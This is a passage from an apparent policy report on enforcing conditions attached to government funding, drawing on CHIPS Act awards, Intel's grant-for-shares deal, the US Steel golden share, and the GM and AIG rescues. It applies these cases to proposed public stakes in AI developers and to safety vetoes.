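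### Laws, contract terms and preferences

The strictest conditions concern China and other "foreign countries of concern". Under the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, for ten years after the award, a recipient and its affiliates may not make any significant deal that materially expands their chip-making capacity in those countries. Older types of chip are partly exempt. The department's rule treats an increase of more than five percent in a factory's capacity as material. According to the Federal Register, the rule's first wording mentioned only existing factories, which seemed to leave companies free to build new ones, and the department later revised it to cover new factories too.

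A company must notify the department of any planned expansion of this kind. The department has 90 days to decide whether the plan would break the agreement. If it would, the company has 45 days to prove that it has dropped the plan. Otherwise, the department must recover the whole award. Officials can waive recovery only if the company agrees to measures that reduce the risk to national security.

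The law's "technology clawback" also requires the department to recover the whole award if a company knowingly engages in joint research or technology licensing with a foreign entity of concern in a field that raises national security concerns. According to SSTI, the programme office said it would have no flexibility in applying this clause. But the commerce secretary decides which technologies raise concerns and must tell the company beforehand. A later secretary could therefore weaken the clause by naming fewer technologies, without excusing a breach.

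Other conditions came from the contracts. The department negotiated profit sharing for 27 of the first 40 projects, according to GAO. If a project earned more than an agreed threshold, the company would pay the government part of the excess. The contracts also set the milestones and most of their dates. However, the law requires the department to set start and completion dates for every project and to recover money progressively if a company misses them.

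Childcare requirements had a weaker legal basis because the law requires applicants to commit to "worker and community investment" but does not mention childcare. GM said in its *CHIPS Act* briefing that it was seeking clarity on the department's authority to impose such requirements. Some agreements still included childcare requirements.

Limits on share buybacks were mostly voluntary. The law bars companies from spending the award itself on buybacks or dividends. The department's funding notice invited applicants to promise not to buy back any shares for five years and counted the promise in their favour, but a company could decline and still win an award. The department could withhold or recover money from a company that broke the promise, according to a letter from Senator Warren's office (2024).

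### Testing the buyback rule

A ban on spending subsidy money on buybacks has the same fungibility problem as the lending conditions. Four Democratic members of Congress pointed out this problem to the commerce secretary (Warren, Casten and colleagues, 2024). Their main example was BAE Systems, a defence company that won the programme's first preliminary award. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Sean Casten asked its American chief executive whether BAE would pause its buybacks for five years. He replied that the company had agreed not to use CHIPS money for buybacks or dividends, and that the whole grant would go on equipment for its chip plant in New Hampshire. He did not say whether BAE would stop buying back shares with other money.

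BAE Systems continued to buy back its own shares. Its *2024 half year results* report that it finished one buyback programme of up to £1.5 billion on 24 July 2024 and began another of the same size the next day. It signed its final CHIPS agreement, for $35.5 million, that November. In 2025 it spent £502 million on buybacks, according to its *2025 full year results*, and the programme was still running in 2026.

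These figures show that the rule did not limit BAE's buybacks, but they are poor evidence that the subsidy paid for them. The award was worth about £27 million, roughly 5 percent of what BAE spent on buybacks in 2025 alone. The company had also announced the second programme in August 2023, four months before it signed preliminary terms for the award. The four members' letter wrongly dates the award to June 2023, which makes the buybacks look more like a response to it. BAE would probably have bought about as many shares without the grant.

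A complete ban on buybacks, which Warren and her colleagues wanted, would have solved the tracing problem. Airlines accepted such a ban in 2020, when they were desperate for money. BAE would hardly have given up a £1.5 billion buyback programme for a £27 million award, and the government had reason to avoid a refusal because it wanted the New Hampshire plant to quadruple its output of chips for defence programmes. A complete ban makes more sense for a company whose award is large compared with its payouts to shareholders.

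The ban would also have had to cover the British parent, which buys the shares, because the award went to BAE's American subsidiary. Congress had dealt with this problem in the limit on foreign expansion by applying it to the recipient's whole corporate group.

### How Intel's award was paid

Intel's agreement of November 2024 offered $7.865 billion, the largest direct grant in the programme, for six projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. Intel had to spend its own money first, and the department would release the grant in stages as Intel reached milestones such as completing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum quantity of chips.

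By August 2025 Intel had received about $2.17 billion, or 28 percent of the award, and $5.695 billion remained. The government was in a strong position because it could refuse to pay for anything Intel hadn't built, and this protection was already of some use. In February 2025 Intel had postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and in July it said it might cancel the project if it couldn't find more customers, according to the Congressional Research Service.

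Withholding money could not make Intel finish the factory, though. CHIPS awards covered a median of only 14.2 percent of a project's expected capital cost, so a typical company had to find about $6 elsewhere for every $1 of grant money. A company without enough customers might well prefer losing the grant to finishing the factory.

### Intel's shares for grants

President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that it should get rid of the CHIPS Act, and later that month created an office to negotiate better deals under it. On 22 August, Intel and the Commerce Department agreed to turn Intel's unpaid grants into a government purchase of Intel shares, on terms set out in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date.

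The government agreed to pay $8.87 billion, combining the $5.695 billion left in Intel's CHIPS award with $3.175 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate programme to supply chips for national security. In return, Intel would issue up to 433.3 million shares, a stake of about 9.9 percent. The average price was $20.47 a share, about 20 percent below the market price, according to Project Blue's *US government acquires 9.9% stake in Intel* (2025).

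The deal closed on 27 August. Intel received the whole $5.695 billion and gave the government 274.6 million shares. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released as the Secure Enclave payments arrived. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the changes to the original agreement.

| Term | Agreement of November 2024 | After August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment of the last $5.695bn | As Intel met milestones | At once |
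| Profit sharing | Part of each project's cash flow above a threshold | None |
| Workforce policies | Set by the agreement | Only what the law requires |
| Spending the award on buybacks or dividends | Banned | Banned |
| Limits on foreign expansion, joint research and licensing | Ten-year expansion limit and technology clawback | Both still apply |
| Selling control to a prohibited foreign buyer | Restricted | Restricted |

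The amendment also changed when a project counted as complete. Each of the six would now be complete once Intel had spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, according to GAO. Intel certified in the same amendment that it had already spent at least that much, so the Ohio project counted as complete about five years before the factory was due to open.

The programme's compliance record looks better than it is because Intel's unmet milestones were no longer required. GAO could therefore report accurately that by April 2026 companies had completed every required milestone by its due date.

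Under the deal, the government can no longer claw back money if Intel fails to build factories, but it still can if Intel helps a foreign rival. According to Intel's second filing, the department may still recover some or all of the awards if the company breaches its remaining obligations. Notebookcheck was therefore only partly right when it reported that the deal would remove the clawback terms from money already paid.

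One new term did concern Intel's future conduct. The government received warrants to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. Intel's finance chief said the deal was meant to discourage such a sale. If Intel's shares were at $30 when it sold control, the government could buy them at a $10 discount, costing other shareholders about $2.4 billion. But at $20 or less, the government would gain nothing from the warrants. The deterrent is therefore weakest when Intel is doing badly and might be most tempted to sell. It also expires after five years, and it penalises a sale without requiring Intel to build anything.

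Financially, the deal was arguably good for taxpayers. The government had promised most of this money as grants and instead got shares for it, worth roughly $11 billion at the time if all of them are released. Other shareholders bore the cost, and Intel gave up its right to the remaining money as a grant. But the government gave up its main way to get the factories built, and the shares are a weak replacement because it must vote with Intel's board on most matters.

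The escrow terms give the government a small reason not to pay. If some Secure Enclave money never reaches Intel, for whatever reason, the government still gets half of the matching shares for free. If it paid none of the $3.175 billion, it would receive 79 million shares, worth $1.6 billion at $20 each.

### Other awards after the change of government

GAO counted amendments at 14 companies, of which Intel's was the most drastic. Nine companies negotiated changes to their workforce programmes, including the removal of childcare requirements and more freedom to move money between activities. Another company moved its project to a different site in the same state.

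Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also wanted companies to build more for the same money. He told senators in June 2025 that a grant of "4% or less" of a project's value seemed more appropriate. A company can meet that target by taking a smaller grant or by promising a larger investment. Micron and the Taiwanese company TSMC promised more investment, and no company has publicly given up part of its grant. Micron received another $275 million. Five months later, in November 2025, it postponed the opening of its first New York factory from 2028 to 2030. Larger promises are a gain only if the new agreements make payments depend on companies keeping them.

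Companies without final agreements had less protection. Twelve had signed preliminary terms but were still waiting for an award in June 2026. Bosch and Powerex had received theirs by mid-July, but Wolfspeed, which had been promised the most (up to $750 million), had not.

By August 2026 the department had ended awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had provided for chip research. In December 2025 it cancelled a $285 million award to a research institute in North Carolina "for convenience", as Plant Services' *$285 million in federal CHIPS Act funding cancelled* (2025) reported. Most of the total was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that ran the new National Semiconductor Technology Center. Natcast's agreement did not include the usual clause letting the government end it for convenience, according to Verdict's *US Commerce Department revokes $7.4bn Biden-era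 grant*. The department instead declared the agreement void, on the grounds that it broke a law on government corporations. Leaving out a cancellation clause is therefore not enough to secure a recipient's funding.

For new awards, the department began to ask for shares from the start. USA Rare Earth, a mining and magnet company, gave the department shares valued at $277 million for a grant of the same size, plus warrants valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. An exchange at full value is closer to an investment than to a subsidy, so it gives the company less reason to accept other duties. Applicants to a September 2025 call for research proposals might have to provide shares, warrants, patent licences or royalties, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D* (2025).

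In May 2026 the department extended this approach to quantum computing. It signed letters of intent with nine companies for $2.013 billion and required a minority stake in each as a condition of the money (Department of Commerce, 2026). IBM would get $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million for factories. Six smaller developers would get up to $100 million each, and a seventh, Diraq, up to $38 million. SiliconANGLE's *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reported that GlobalFoundries' stake would be about 1 percent and that the department did not disclose the others.

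The letters are not binding, and the final agreements may add detailed milestones. The announcement names the engineering problems that each company will work on, such as error rates or optical losses, but gives no targets or dates. The shares are the only condition it states. They could earn taxpayers a return if a company succeeds, but they do not oblige the company to solve the problem it was paid to work on.

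### Why some conditions lasted

At Intel, the conditions that survived were mostly those in the CHIPS Act, while the amendment removed most of those the department had added by contract. Officials could delete a contract term if the company agreed, and Intel had good reason to agree. The workforce terms are the clearest example, because the new administration had little interest in them but the amendment kept whatever the law required.

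The comparison is less convincing for the limits on foreign expansion and technology sharing. The Trump administration also wanted to restrict China's chip industry, so it might have kept these limits even if they had existed only in the contract. No administration has yet wanted to drop them. If one tries to, outsiders may struggle to stop it, because Congress exempted the secretary's decisions on the expansion limit from the usual rules for challenging agency actions in court.

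The conditions on timing are a better test, and the law did less well on them. It requires a completion date for every project. If a project is delayed, the secretary may waive recovery of the funding only after formally finding that the company could not have foreseen or controlled the cause, and must notify Congress within 15 days of the waiver. Intel had blamed the Ohio delay partly on its own business needs, which would have been hard to fit into that exception. The department redefined completion as money spent, so there was no longer a delay that needed a waiver. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could decide that all or part of the deal was unauthorised.

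The law also required the department to set up the semiconductor technology center and an industry advisory committee. The department cancelled the center's award and did not renew the committee's charter. GAO found that the department had no detailed plan for meeting either requirement. A legal duty is harder to remove than a contract term, but officials can still neglect it, and an auditor can only recommend that they comply.

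### When a condition should change

Some of these changes were sensible. The department agreed to let one company finish two projects two years late so that it could add a third at another site, which would open sooner. Insisting on the original dates might have delayed the supply of chips. Forcing Intel to complete a factory without customers would have wasted a lot of money, most of it Intel's.

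Milestone payments already allow for this kind of failure. If demand is weak, the company can build more slowly and the government pays later or not at all. The department could have postponed Intel's due dates and kept the money tied to production. A struggling company may need cash before it can reach any milestone, as Moderna did. That would justify paying part of the money early, but it is a weak reason to pay all of it and drop the remaining milestones.

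AI safety requirements will need to change more often than factory schedules, since a test written for one generation of models may be useless for the next. A funder could let officials replace a test with one at least as demanding, but require them to publish a reason and notify the legislature before dropping a test without replacing it. The law should also define what counts as passing. Otherwise a later administration could keep the testing requirement but accept a developer's statement of its safety spending as a pass.

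## Taking shares, board seats or a veto

A funding agreement can only cover decisions that its drafters foresaw. If an agreement requires a frontier developer to test each model before public release, and the developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, it has broken no promise, even if the model is dangerous. A funder with votes in the company or a seat on its board could still object, but only some kinds of ownership stake give the funder a say in such decisions.

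| Stake | Does the holder gain if the company grows? | Say over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Non-voting preferred stock | Little, because the dividend is usually fixed | Usually none while the company pays its dividends |
| Warrants | Yes, once the share price passes the fixed price | None until the holder buys the shares |
| Voting shares | Yes | Votes on directors, mergers and other major changes |
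| Board seat | Not from the seat itself | One vote on whatever the board decides |
| Golden share | Usually not | A veto over listed decisions |

Non-voting shares can give a government voting rights in certain circumstances. If a bank that received TARP funds missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could elect two directors to the bank's board, a right it first used in July 2011. But directors of American companies owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, whoever appointed them. A director chosen by the government can learn of plans early and argue against them, but can't simply follow the government's orders and can be outvoted by the rest of the board.

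A golden share is a single share with a veto over listed decisions. Britain, Brazil and China have long used such shares to keep influence over privatised industries such as defence, according to Fortune (2025). The list can have gaps, just as a contract can, but the holder can block a listed decision beforehand, while a funder with only a contract may have to seek a remedy afterwards.

### General Motors and Chrysler

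The Treasury lent money to GM and Chrysler in the winter of 2008–09 on condition that they produce plans for returning to profit. In March 2009 the new Obama administration rejected both plans. It gave GM 60 days to write a tougher one and Chrysler 30 days to complete a partnership with Fiat. It also made GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, step down. The Treasury did not yet control any of GM's votes, but it could insist because GM would have run out of cash without more loans.

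Chrysler went into bankruptcy at the end of April, after what Steven Rattner, who had led the government's team, called a revolt by its lenders (*Car Czar speaks*, 2009). GM followed on 1 June. The Treasury ended up with about 61 percent of the reorganised GM and just under 10 percent of Chrysler.

The government wrote the companies' production commitments into contracts rather than relying on its votes. Chrysler promised either to build at least 40 percent as many vehicles in the United States as it sold there, or to keep its American output at or above 90 percent of the 2008 level. GM promised to use commercially reasonable best efforts to keep its American production at or above 90 percent of the level in its business plan. Annual US car sales rose from 10.4 million in 2009 to 15.5 million in 2013, so the commitments probably added little to what the companies would have built without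 them.

The shares mattered more for choosing GM's board, which was the government's main way of influencing the company. The Treasury picked most of the new directors, then gave up most of the control a majority owner could have used by saying it would vote only on core matters such as board elections and major transactions. Within six months the board had made two large decisions that were not part of the rescue plan. It cancelled the sale of Opel, GM's main European business, and pushed out Fritz Henderson, who had replaced Wagoner eight months earlier. The administration said the board had acted alone on Henderson.

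The Treasury sold its Chrysler stake to Fiat in 2011 and its last GM shares in December 2013. *The Chrysler and General Motors bankruptcies*, a chapter published by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, concludes that the government's intervention distorted the bankruptcy process and that ordinary bankruptcy might well have saved both companies. The second conclusion seems optimistic, because few private lenders could have financed two bankruptcies of that size in early 2009.

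### AIG and the Starr lawsuit

AIG told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on 12 September 2008 that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. Within days it needed more than $75 billion, according to the Federal Circuit's 2017 appeal ruling on the rescue, *Starr International Company v. United States*. On 16 September the Federal Reserve offered an $85 billion loan in return for 79.9 percent of the company. The treasury secretary also told the chief executive, Robert Willumstad, that he would be replaced. As at GM, the government removed the chief executive while it was still only a lender. All but one of AIG's directors thought the terms unfavourable but better than bankruptcy.

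The government put its AIG shares in a trust, and three trustees voted the shares for the Treasury's benefit. The government sold the shares in 2011 and 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion, and AIG repaid the loan plus about $6.7 billion in interest and fees.

Starr International, a large AIG shareholder controlled by the company's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued the government in 2011. It argued that the law allowed the Federal Reserve to lend to AIG but not to demand shares in return. In 2015 the Court of Federal Claims agreed and called the demand an "illegal exaction". Under the court's test, quoted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits*, the government commits an illegal exaction if it may lawfully take some action, such as making a loan, but demands property in return without legal authority. Under this reasoning,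 AIG's consent could not make the demand lawful.

The court still awarded Starr nothing, reasoning that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. The Federal Reserve (2015) replied that its actions had been legal and its terms "appropriately tough".

*Starr International Co. v. United States*, a comment in the Harvard Law Review, found both halves of the ruling weak. The Federal Reserve Act lets the central bank attach "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" to emergency loans and gives the Federal Reserve banks incidental powers, which could include taking shares. On damages, the Supreme Court decided a week after the ruling, in a case about raisins, that the government must normally pay market value for property it takes. If the same rule applied to AIG's shares, a court could not treat them as worthless just because they would have been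 worthless without the loan. Starr had put the shareholders' loss at around $40 billion.

In 2017, the Federal Circuit threw out the 2015 finding without deciding whether the government could demand the shares. It held that the claim belonged to AIG, because issuing new shares had diluted every existing share equally. AIG's board had already refused to sue. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*.

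It is therefore unclear whether a public lender may take shares when its statute doesn't mention them. In practice the appeal ruling makes a challenge harder, since a company that wants the deal is unlikely to sue and its shareholders may be unable to. But a funder would be unwise to rely on the lack of a challenge. Congress removed the doubt for TARP by writing warrants into the law, and a funder that wants shares in an AI company should first ask for similar authority.

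The appeal also shows that a majority owner can face lawsuits from other shareholders that a lender would usually avoid. The judges held that bargaining power over a desperate company did not by itself make the government a controlling shareholder. But the government did have control by mid-2009, when AIG's shareholders voted on a share consolidation, and it accepted that Starr could sue it directly over that vote. The government won that claim on the facts.

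### The golden share in US Steel

In June 2025 the government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel for nearly $15 billion in return for a golden share. The government provided no money, and its leverage came from its power to block the purchase. According to Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm, the share lets the government veto:

- cuts to promised investment
- a change of name or headquarters, or a move of the company's legal home abroad
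- moving production or jobs out of the country
- large purchases of competing American businesses
- some decisions on closing or idling plants and on trade, labour and foreign sourcing.

The share pays no dividend and carries no other votes. Weil's *Presidential action regarding Nippon Steel establishes two new significant CFIUS precedents* reports that the share lets the government appoint one "independent" director and that the underlying security agreement is not public.

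Within months, in September 2025, the administration invoked the share over US Steel's plant in Granite City, Illinois, as Fortune reported. The company had planned to stop sending steel slabs there for processing but to keep paying the plant's roughly 800 workers. It dropped the plan after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, warned that the president would use his veto. The threat worked faster than a lawsuit could have, but it also kept a plant running that the company thought it didn't need.

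In November 2025, Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Shapiro is not independent of the administration, though he may be of US Steel. The same letter delegated the veto powers to William Kimmitt, a trade official.

The company's charter is unusual in naming a particular president. It requires the written consent of "Donald J. Trump or President Trump's Designee" while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The White House said that the share belonged to whoever is president, but under the charter a future president would have to act through the two departments.

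The veto covers moving jobs abroad but not moving them to non-union plants in the United States, a gap that had worried the steelworkers' union, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Labour experts in the article expected the veto to help the union in its 2026 pay talks, because the company had already conceded some job protections. They also thought the company might resist higher wages because it was less free to change its investments. One called the share a "wild card", since its value to workers depends on who is president.

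### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea of a government stake with the Trump administration in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the public could become a partner in the AI "revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). That morning David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had warned that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of companies and government.

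In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake in the company (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI reportedly proposes handing US government 5 percent stake*, 2026). Altman wanted the other leading AI companies to do the same, according to Moon (*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, 2026). Investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, so the stake would have been worth more than $42.5 billion. The money was meant for a fund that would pay the public.

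According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, the talks were very preliminary and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, unlike the government's Intel stake, which it took under the CHIPS Act. No agreement seems to have followed by early December 2026. OpenAI would get no grant or loan in return for its shares, so the government would have little leverage to add safety requirements.

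Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take far more by law. His bill of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* says a commission would use the shares' votes to block decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate its seven members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commission, whose goals would include public safety, would also place directors on each company's board, according to the American Action Forum, a conservative policy group. With exactly half the votes, it could defeat any ordinary shareholder resolution but would need another shareholder's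 support to pass one.

CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If the bill has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Would an owner regulate less?

The main safety objection to public stakes is that they give the government a conflict of interest. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

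1. A government that owns shares gains when the company becomes more valuable.
2. Some safety rules make the company less valuable, for example by delaying a release.
3. The officials who write or enforce the rules care about the government's gain.
4. So the government will regulate the company less than it would if it owned no shares.

The first premise is true, but a small stake would add only a little to the share of profit the government already takes in tax. The federal government takes 21 percent of a company's taxable profit. Owning 5 percent of the company would entitle it to 5 percent of the remaining 79, bringing its total to about 25 percent. Under Sanders's bill the total would be 60.5 percent. Unlike corporate tax, which gives the government an interest in every profitable company, a stake in OpenAI alone would give it a reason to favour OpenAI over its rivals.

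The second premise holds for some rules. If a delayed release cut OpenAI's value by 2 percent, a 5 percent stake would lose about $850 million. But a government also bears much of the harm from a serious accident, which private shareholders mostly don't. If officials weighed both properly, $850 million would seldom change their decision. They might give the loss on the shares too much weight, though, because it would be visible the same day, while the accident might never happen.

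The third premise matters most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Axios reported that the White House was discussing a stake in OpenAI while also deciding when the company could widely release its most powerful models. Treasury officials concerned about repayment pressed for looser pay limits at AIG. But the Obama administration set rules to roughly double fuel-economy standards in 2012, when the Treasury was still GM's largest shareholder.

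GM's faulty ignition switches, which could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, are weaker evidence for the objection than the timing suggests. Federal safety regulators considered a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and decided against it. They made the same decision in 2010, when the government owned most of the company. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares, and a compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulators' mistake probably had more to do with how they read the crash data than with the Treasury's shares.

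AI companies may expect more favourable treatment if the government holds a stake in them, whether or not they would get it. The Decoder suggested that a stake could shield OpenAI from regulation, and Zuckerman thought that OpenAI and Anthropic might be seeking insurance against regulation (*Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). Quartz reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren feared a stake would also give the government a reason to rescue the companies.

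### Limiting the conflict

One answer is to let an independent fund hold the shares. At AIG, a trust voted the government's shares, but the Treasury still stood to gain from them, and Treasury officials still pressed for higher pay at AIG. GM is a more encouraging case because the Treasury mostly kept its promise not to run the company. An AI fund would be safer if it held equal stakes in all the leading developers and had no role in regulating them. It would then have no reason to favour one developer, though the government could still be tempted to go easy on all of them. Sanders's commission would have a harder job because it would need to use its votes to protect the public while managing a fund that pays the public dividends.

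Non-voting shares are meant to keep politicians from meddling in the business. They give the funder no say over decisions and leave its financial conflict in place, so they are a poor choice for a funder that cares mainly about safety. Preferred stock with a fixed dividend is better because its holder gains little from the company's growth, but the Treasury usually took warrants with it, which let it profit from that growth.

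A veto limited to safety fits the purpose best. A golden share without dividends gives its holder no financial reason to want the company to grow. The golden share in US Steel suggests that such a veto can change a company's plans quickly, and also that politicians may use it to protect jobs. For an AI company, the veto could cover releasing or internally using a model that has failed an agreed test, moving the model abroad, and selling control of the company. An agency that tests models should hold the veto and have to publish its reasons. The agency could also have the right to pause any other step for 30 days if it sees a risk of severe harm, which would help it deal with decisions that nobody foresaw.

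The rescues offer less support for buying a large stake to get this kind of control. The government was acting as a lender when it replaced the chief executives of GM and AIG, and both companies were about to run out of money. A funder with that much leverage can ask for a safety veto without buying a stake.

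## Checking compliance and penalising breach

A veto over models that fail a safety test is of little use if the company skips the test and nobody finds out. A company that would gain by breaking a condition will usually comply only if it expects the funder to discover the breach and act on it. Governments have often discovered breaches but failed to act on them.

### Who can check

| Checker | What it can do | Main weakness |
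|---|---|---|
| Funding agency | Demand reports and withhold support | A breach makes its own programme look bad |
| Special inspector general | Subpoena documents and investigate crimes | Can't make the agency follow its advice |
| Legislature's auditor, such as GAO | Examine the agency's records and publish what it finds | Can only recommend |
| Outside auditor or monitor | Judge technical work that officials can't | May depend on the company for its income |
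| Whistleblower | Report what happened inside the company | Risks a career by doing so |

The funding agency usually hears of problems first, because recipients report to it. The Treasury's Office of Internal Review checked whether all the TARP companies complied with the pay rules. By February 2011 it had found that the vast majority did, but it had published no documents, so outsiders could not check this finding. Romero (2013), in *Statement of the Honorable Christy Romero*, told Congress that the Treasury official who set executives' pay had called spending two extra hours on one justification a "waste of time".

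GAO has less reason to protect a programme, but agencies can ignore its advice. GAO (2025) credits its pandemic work with at least $43.9 billion in financial benefits, about a third of it from tighter controls on small-business loans and grants. These figures are GAO's own estimates, and the benefits depended on agencies taking its advice.

### TARP's inspector general

Congress created SIGTARP in the law that set up TARP. The U.S. Code gave it the powers of other federal inspectors general, including the authority to subpoena documents. Its special agents investigated crimes from five field offices. They could not bring charges, so they relied on the Justice Department or state prosecutors.

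According to SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*, its investigations had led prosecutors to charge 476 defendants by the end of 2023. Courts sent 328 of them to prison, including 75 bankers. The office also reported enforcement actions against 25 companies and other entities, and recoveries of more than $11.4 billion.

Most of that money came late. By February 2013, courts had ordered defendants to return $4.15 billion, but National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date* (2015) reports that the office had recovered only $1.58 billion almost seven years after TARP began. That was 14 percent of its eventual total, assuming that it counted the same way throughout.

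The convictions are weak evidence that companies kept their funding conditions, because few of the best-known cases were about conditions. At least 121 of those convicted had scammed homeowners seeking mortgage relief. SIGTARP's *Notable Investigations* features General Motors, which hid its ignition-switch defect, and United Commercial Bank, which did not write down a loan secured by a warehouse of fake electronics. TARP's contracts with banks also required little, so banks had few conditions to breach.

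Perhaps the office's most useful intervention was its investigation of Colonial Bank, which was hiding a massive fraud and later failed. The investigation stopped $555 million of TARP funds before they were paid to the bank, which is much easier than recovering money afterwards.

SIGTARP had less success with the Treasury. Like any inspector general, it could embarrass an agency but not write the agency's rules. By February 2013 the Treasury had not carried out 50 of SIGTARP's 114 recommendations, including several on pay.

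Congress set SIGTARP to last as long as TARP. The last TARP programmes had closed by 30 September 2023, according to GAO's *Office of Financial Stability's Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), and the Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (2024) reported in July 2024 that SIGTARP had ended its operations. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Pandemic Recovery in 2020 but did not renew it, so it closed in March 2025 with about 40 cases unfinished, according to Government Executive's *End of pandemic inspector general's office could hurt ongoing efforts* (2025). If Congress had also closed SIGTARP after five years, other agencies would have had to pursue most of the $11.4 billion.

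### Fraud in the pandemic programmes

Forty-eight agencies distributed $4.5 trillion of pandemic relief. GAO's *COVID-19 Relief* (2025) lists reliance on self-certification among the things that made fraud easier. An applicant could often get money by signing a statement that it qualified.

Fraud in unemployment benefits alone probably came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11 to 15 percent of the benefits paid, according to GAO's *More Fraud Has Been Found in Federal COVID Funding*. The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran the other two programmes with the heaviest losses. Its inspector general flagged as "potentially fraudulent" $64 billion of loans from the Paycheck Protection Program, which helped small firms keep their staff, and $136 billion of disaster loans, together about a sixth of what the SBA approved. The SBA released a contradictory report within hours, as the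 chairman of the House Committee on Small Business complained.

The government punished many people for pandemic relief fraud but recovered little of the money. By the end of 2024, the Justice Department had charged at least 3,096 defendants, of whom 2,532 had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Four in five of those sentenced went to prison. Civil settlements and judgments came to a little over $500 million. By the end of 2023, forfeitures had brought in about $1 billion, and courts had ordered $882 million in restitution, which defendants may never pay in full. Together these amounts are less than 1 percent of the estimated fraud, although some banks and borrowers also returned money without a court case.

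Collection was slow even where officials already had suspicions. In April 2026 SBA (2026) announced that it had sent 562,000 suspect loans from 2020 and 2021, worth $22.2 billion, to the Treasury for collection. Its inspector general had investigated fewer than 1,000 of the borrowers, about one in 560. The announcement blames the delay on the Biden administration in very partisan terms, but the odds of investigation would matter more to a borrower deciding whether to cheat than who was to blame for them.

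In a second announcement that June, the SBA said it had also suspended many borrowers, which bars them from future small-business and disaster loans (SBA, 2026). Suspension is a real penalty for a company that expects to need help again, but not for someone who invented a business to get one loan.

The House Committee on Small Business' *COVID-19 Pandemic Loan Fraud Staff Report* concluded that future programmes should avoid self-certification. That goes a bit far, because slow checks also do harm. Aviation contractors dismissed thousands of workers while waiting for the Treasury to process their agreements. A funder in a hurry could accept a signed statement for the first payment and verify it before the second.

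An AI funder will deal with a handful of well-known developers, so it is unlikely to lend to fake businesses. But it will have the same problem checking facts that only the recipient can see, such as whether staff finished a test before they started using a model internally.

### The False Claims Act

The False Claims Act gives employees a reason to reveal such facts. It lets the government, or a private person acting on its behalf, sue anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for public money. A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 30 percent of the recovery. If a developer's false test certificate cost the government $100 million, the developer would owe at least $300 million, and the engineer who exposed it could receive $45 million to $90 million.

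The government's first settlement of a pandemic case brought by a whistleblower under the Act was much smaller. In 2021 the owner of a jet charter company paid $287,055 to settle allegations that he had spent $98,929 of a payroll loan on himself. The payment was 2.9 times the amount in dispute.

Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act exceeded $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, and whistleblowers filed a record 1,297 suits, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Not all of that money has been collected, because the total includes a $1.6 billion verdict still on appeal, according to the Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026). Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) notes that more than $5.7 billion came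 from health care, so these figures are a poor guide to how the Act would work on safety requirements in a funding agreement.

A plaintiff must prove more than a broken promise to win. The Supreme Court set out what else is required in a case about Yarushka Rivera, a young woman who died of a reaction to medication for bipolar disorder. Medicaid, the public insurance programme, had been paying for her treatment at a clinic where few employees were licensed to provide mental health care. Only one of the five professionals who treated her had the right licence, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Supreme Court Decides a Huge False Claims Act Case* (2016).

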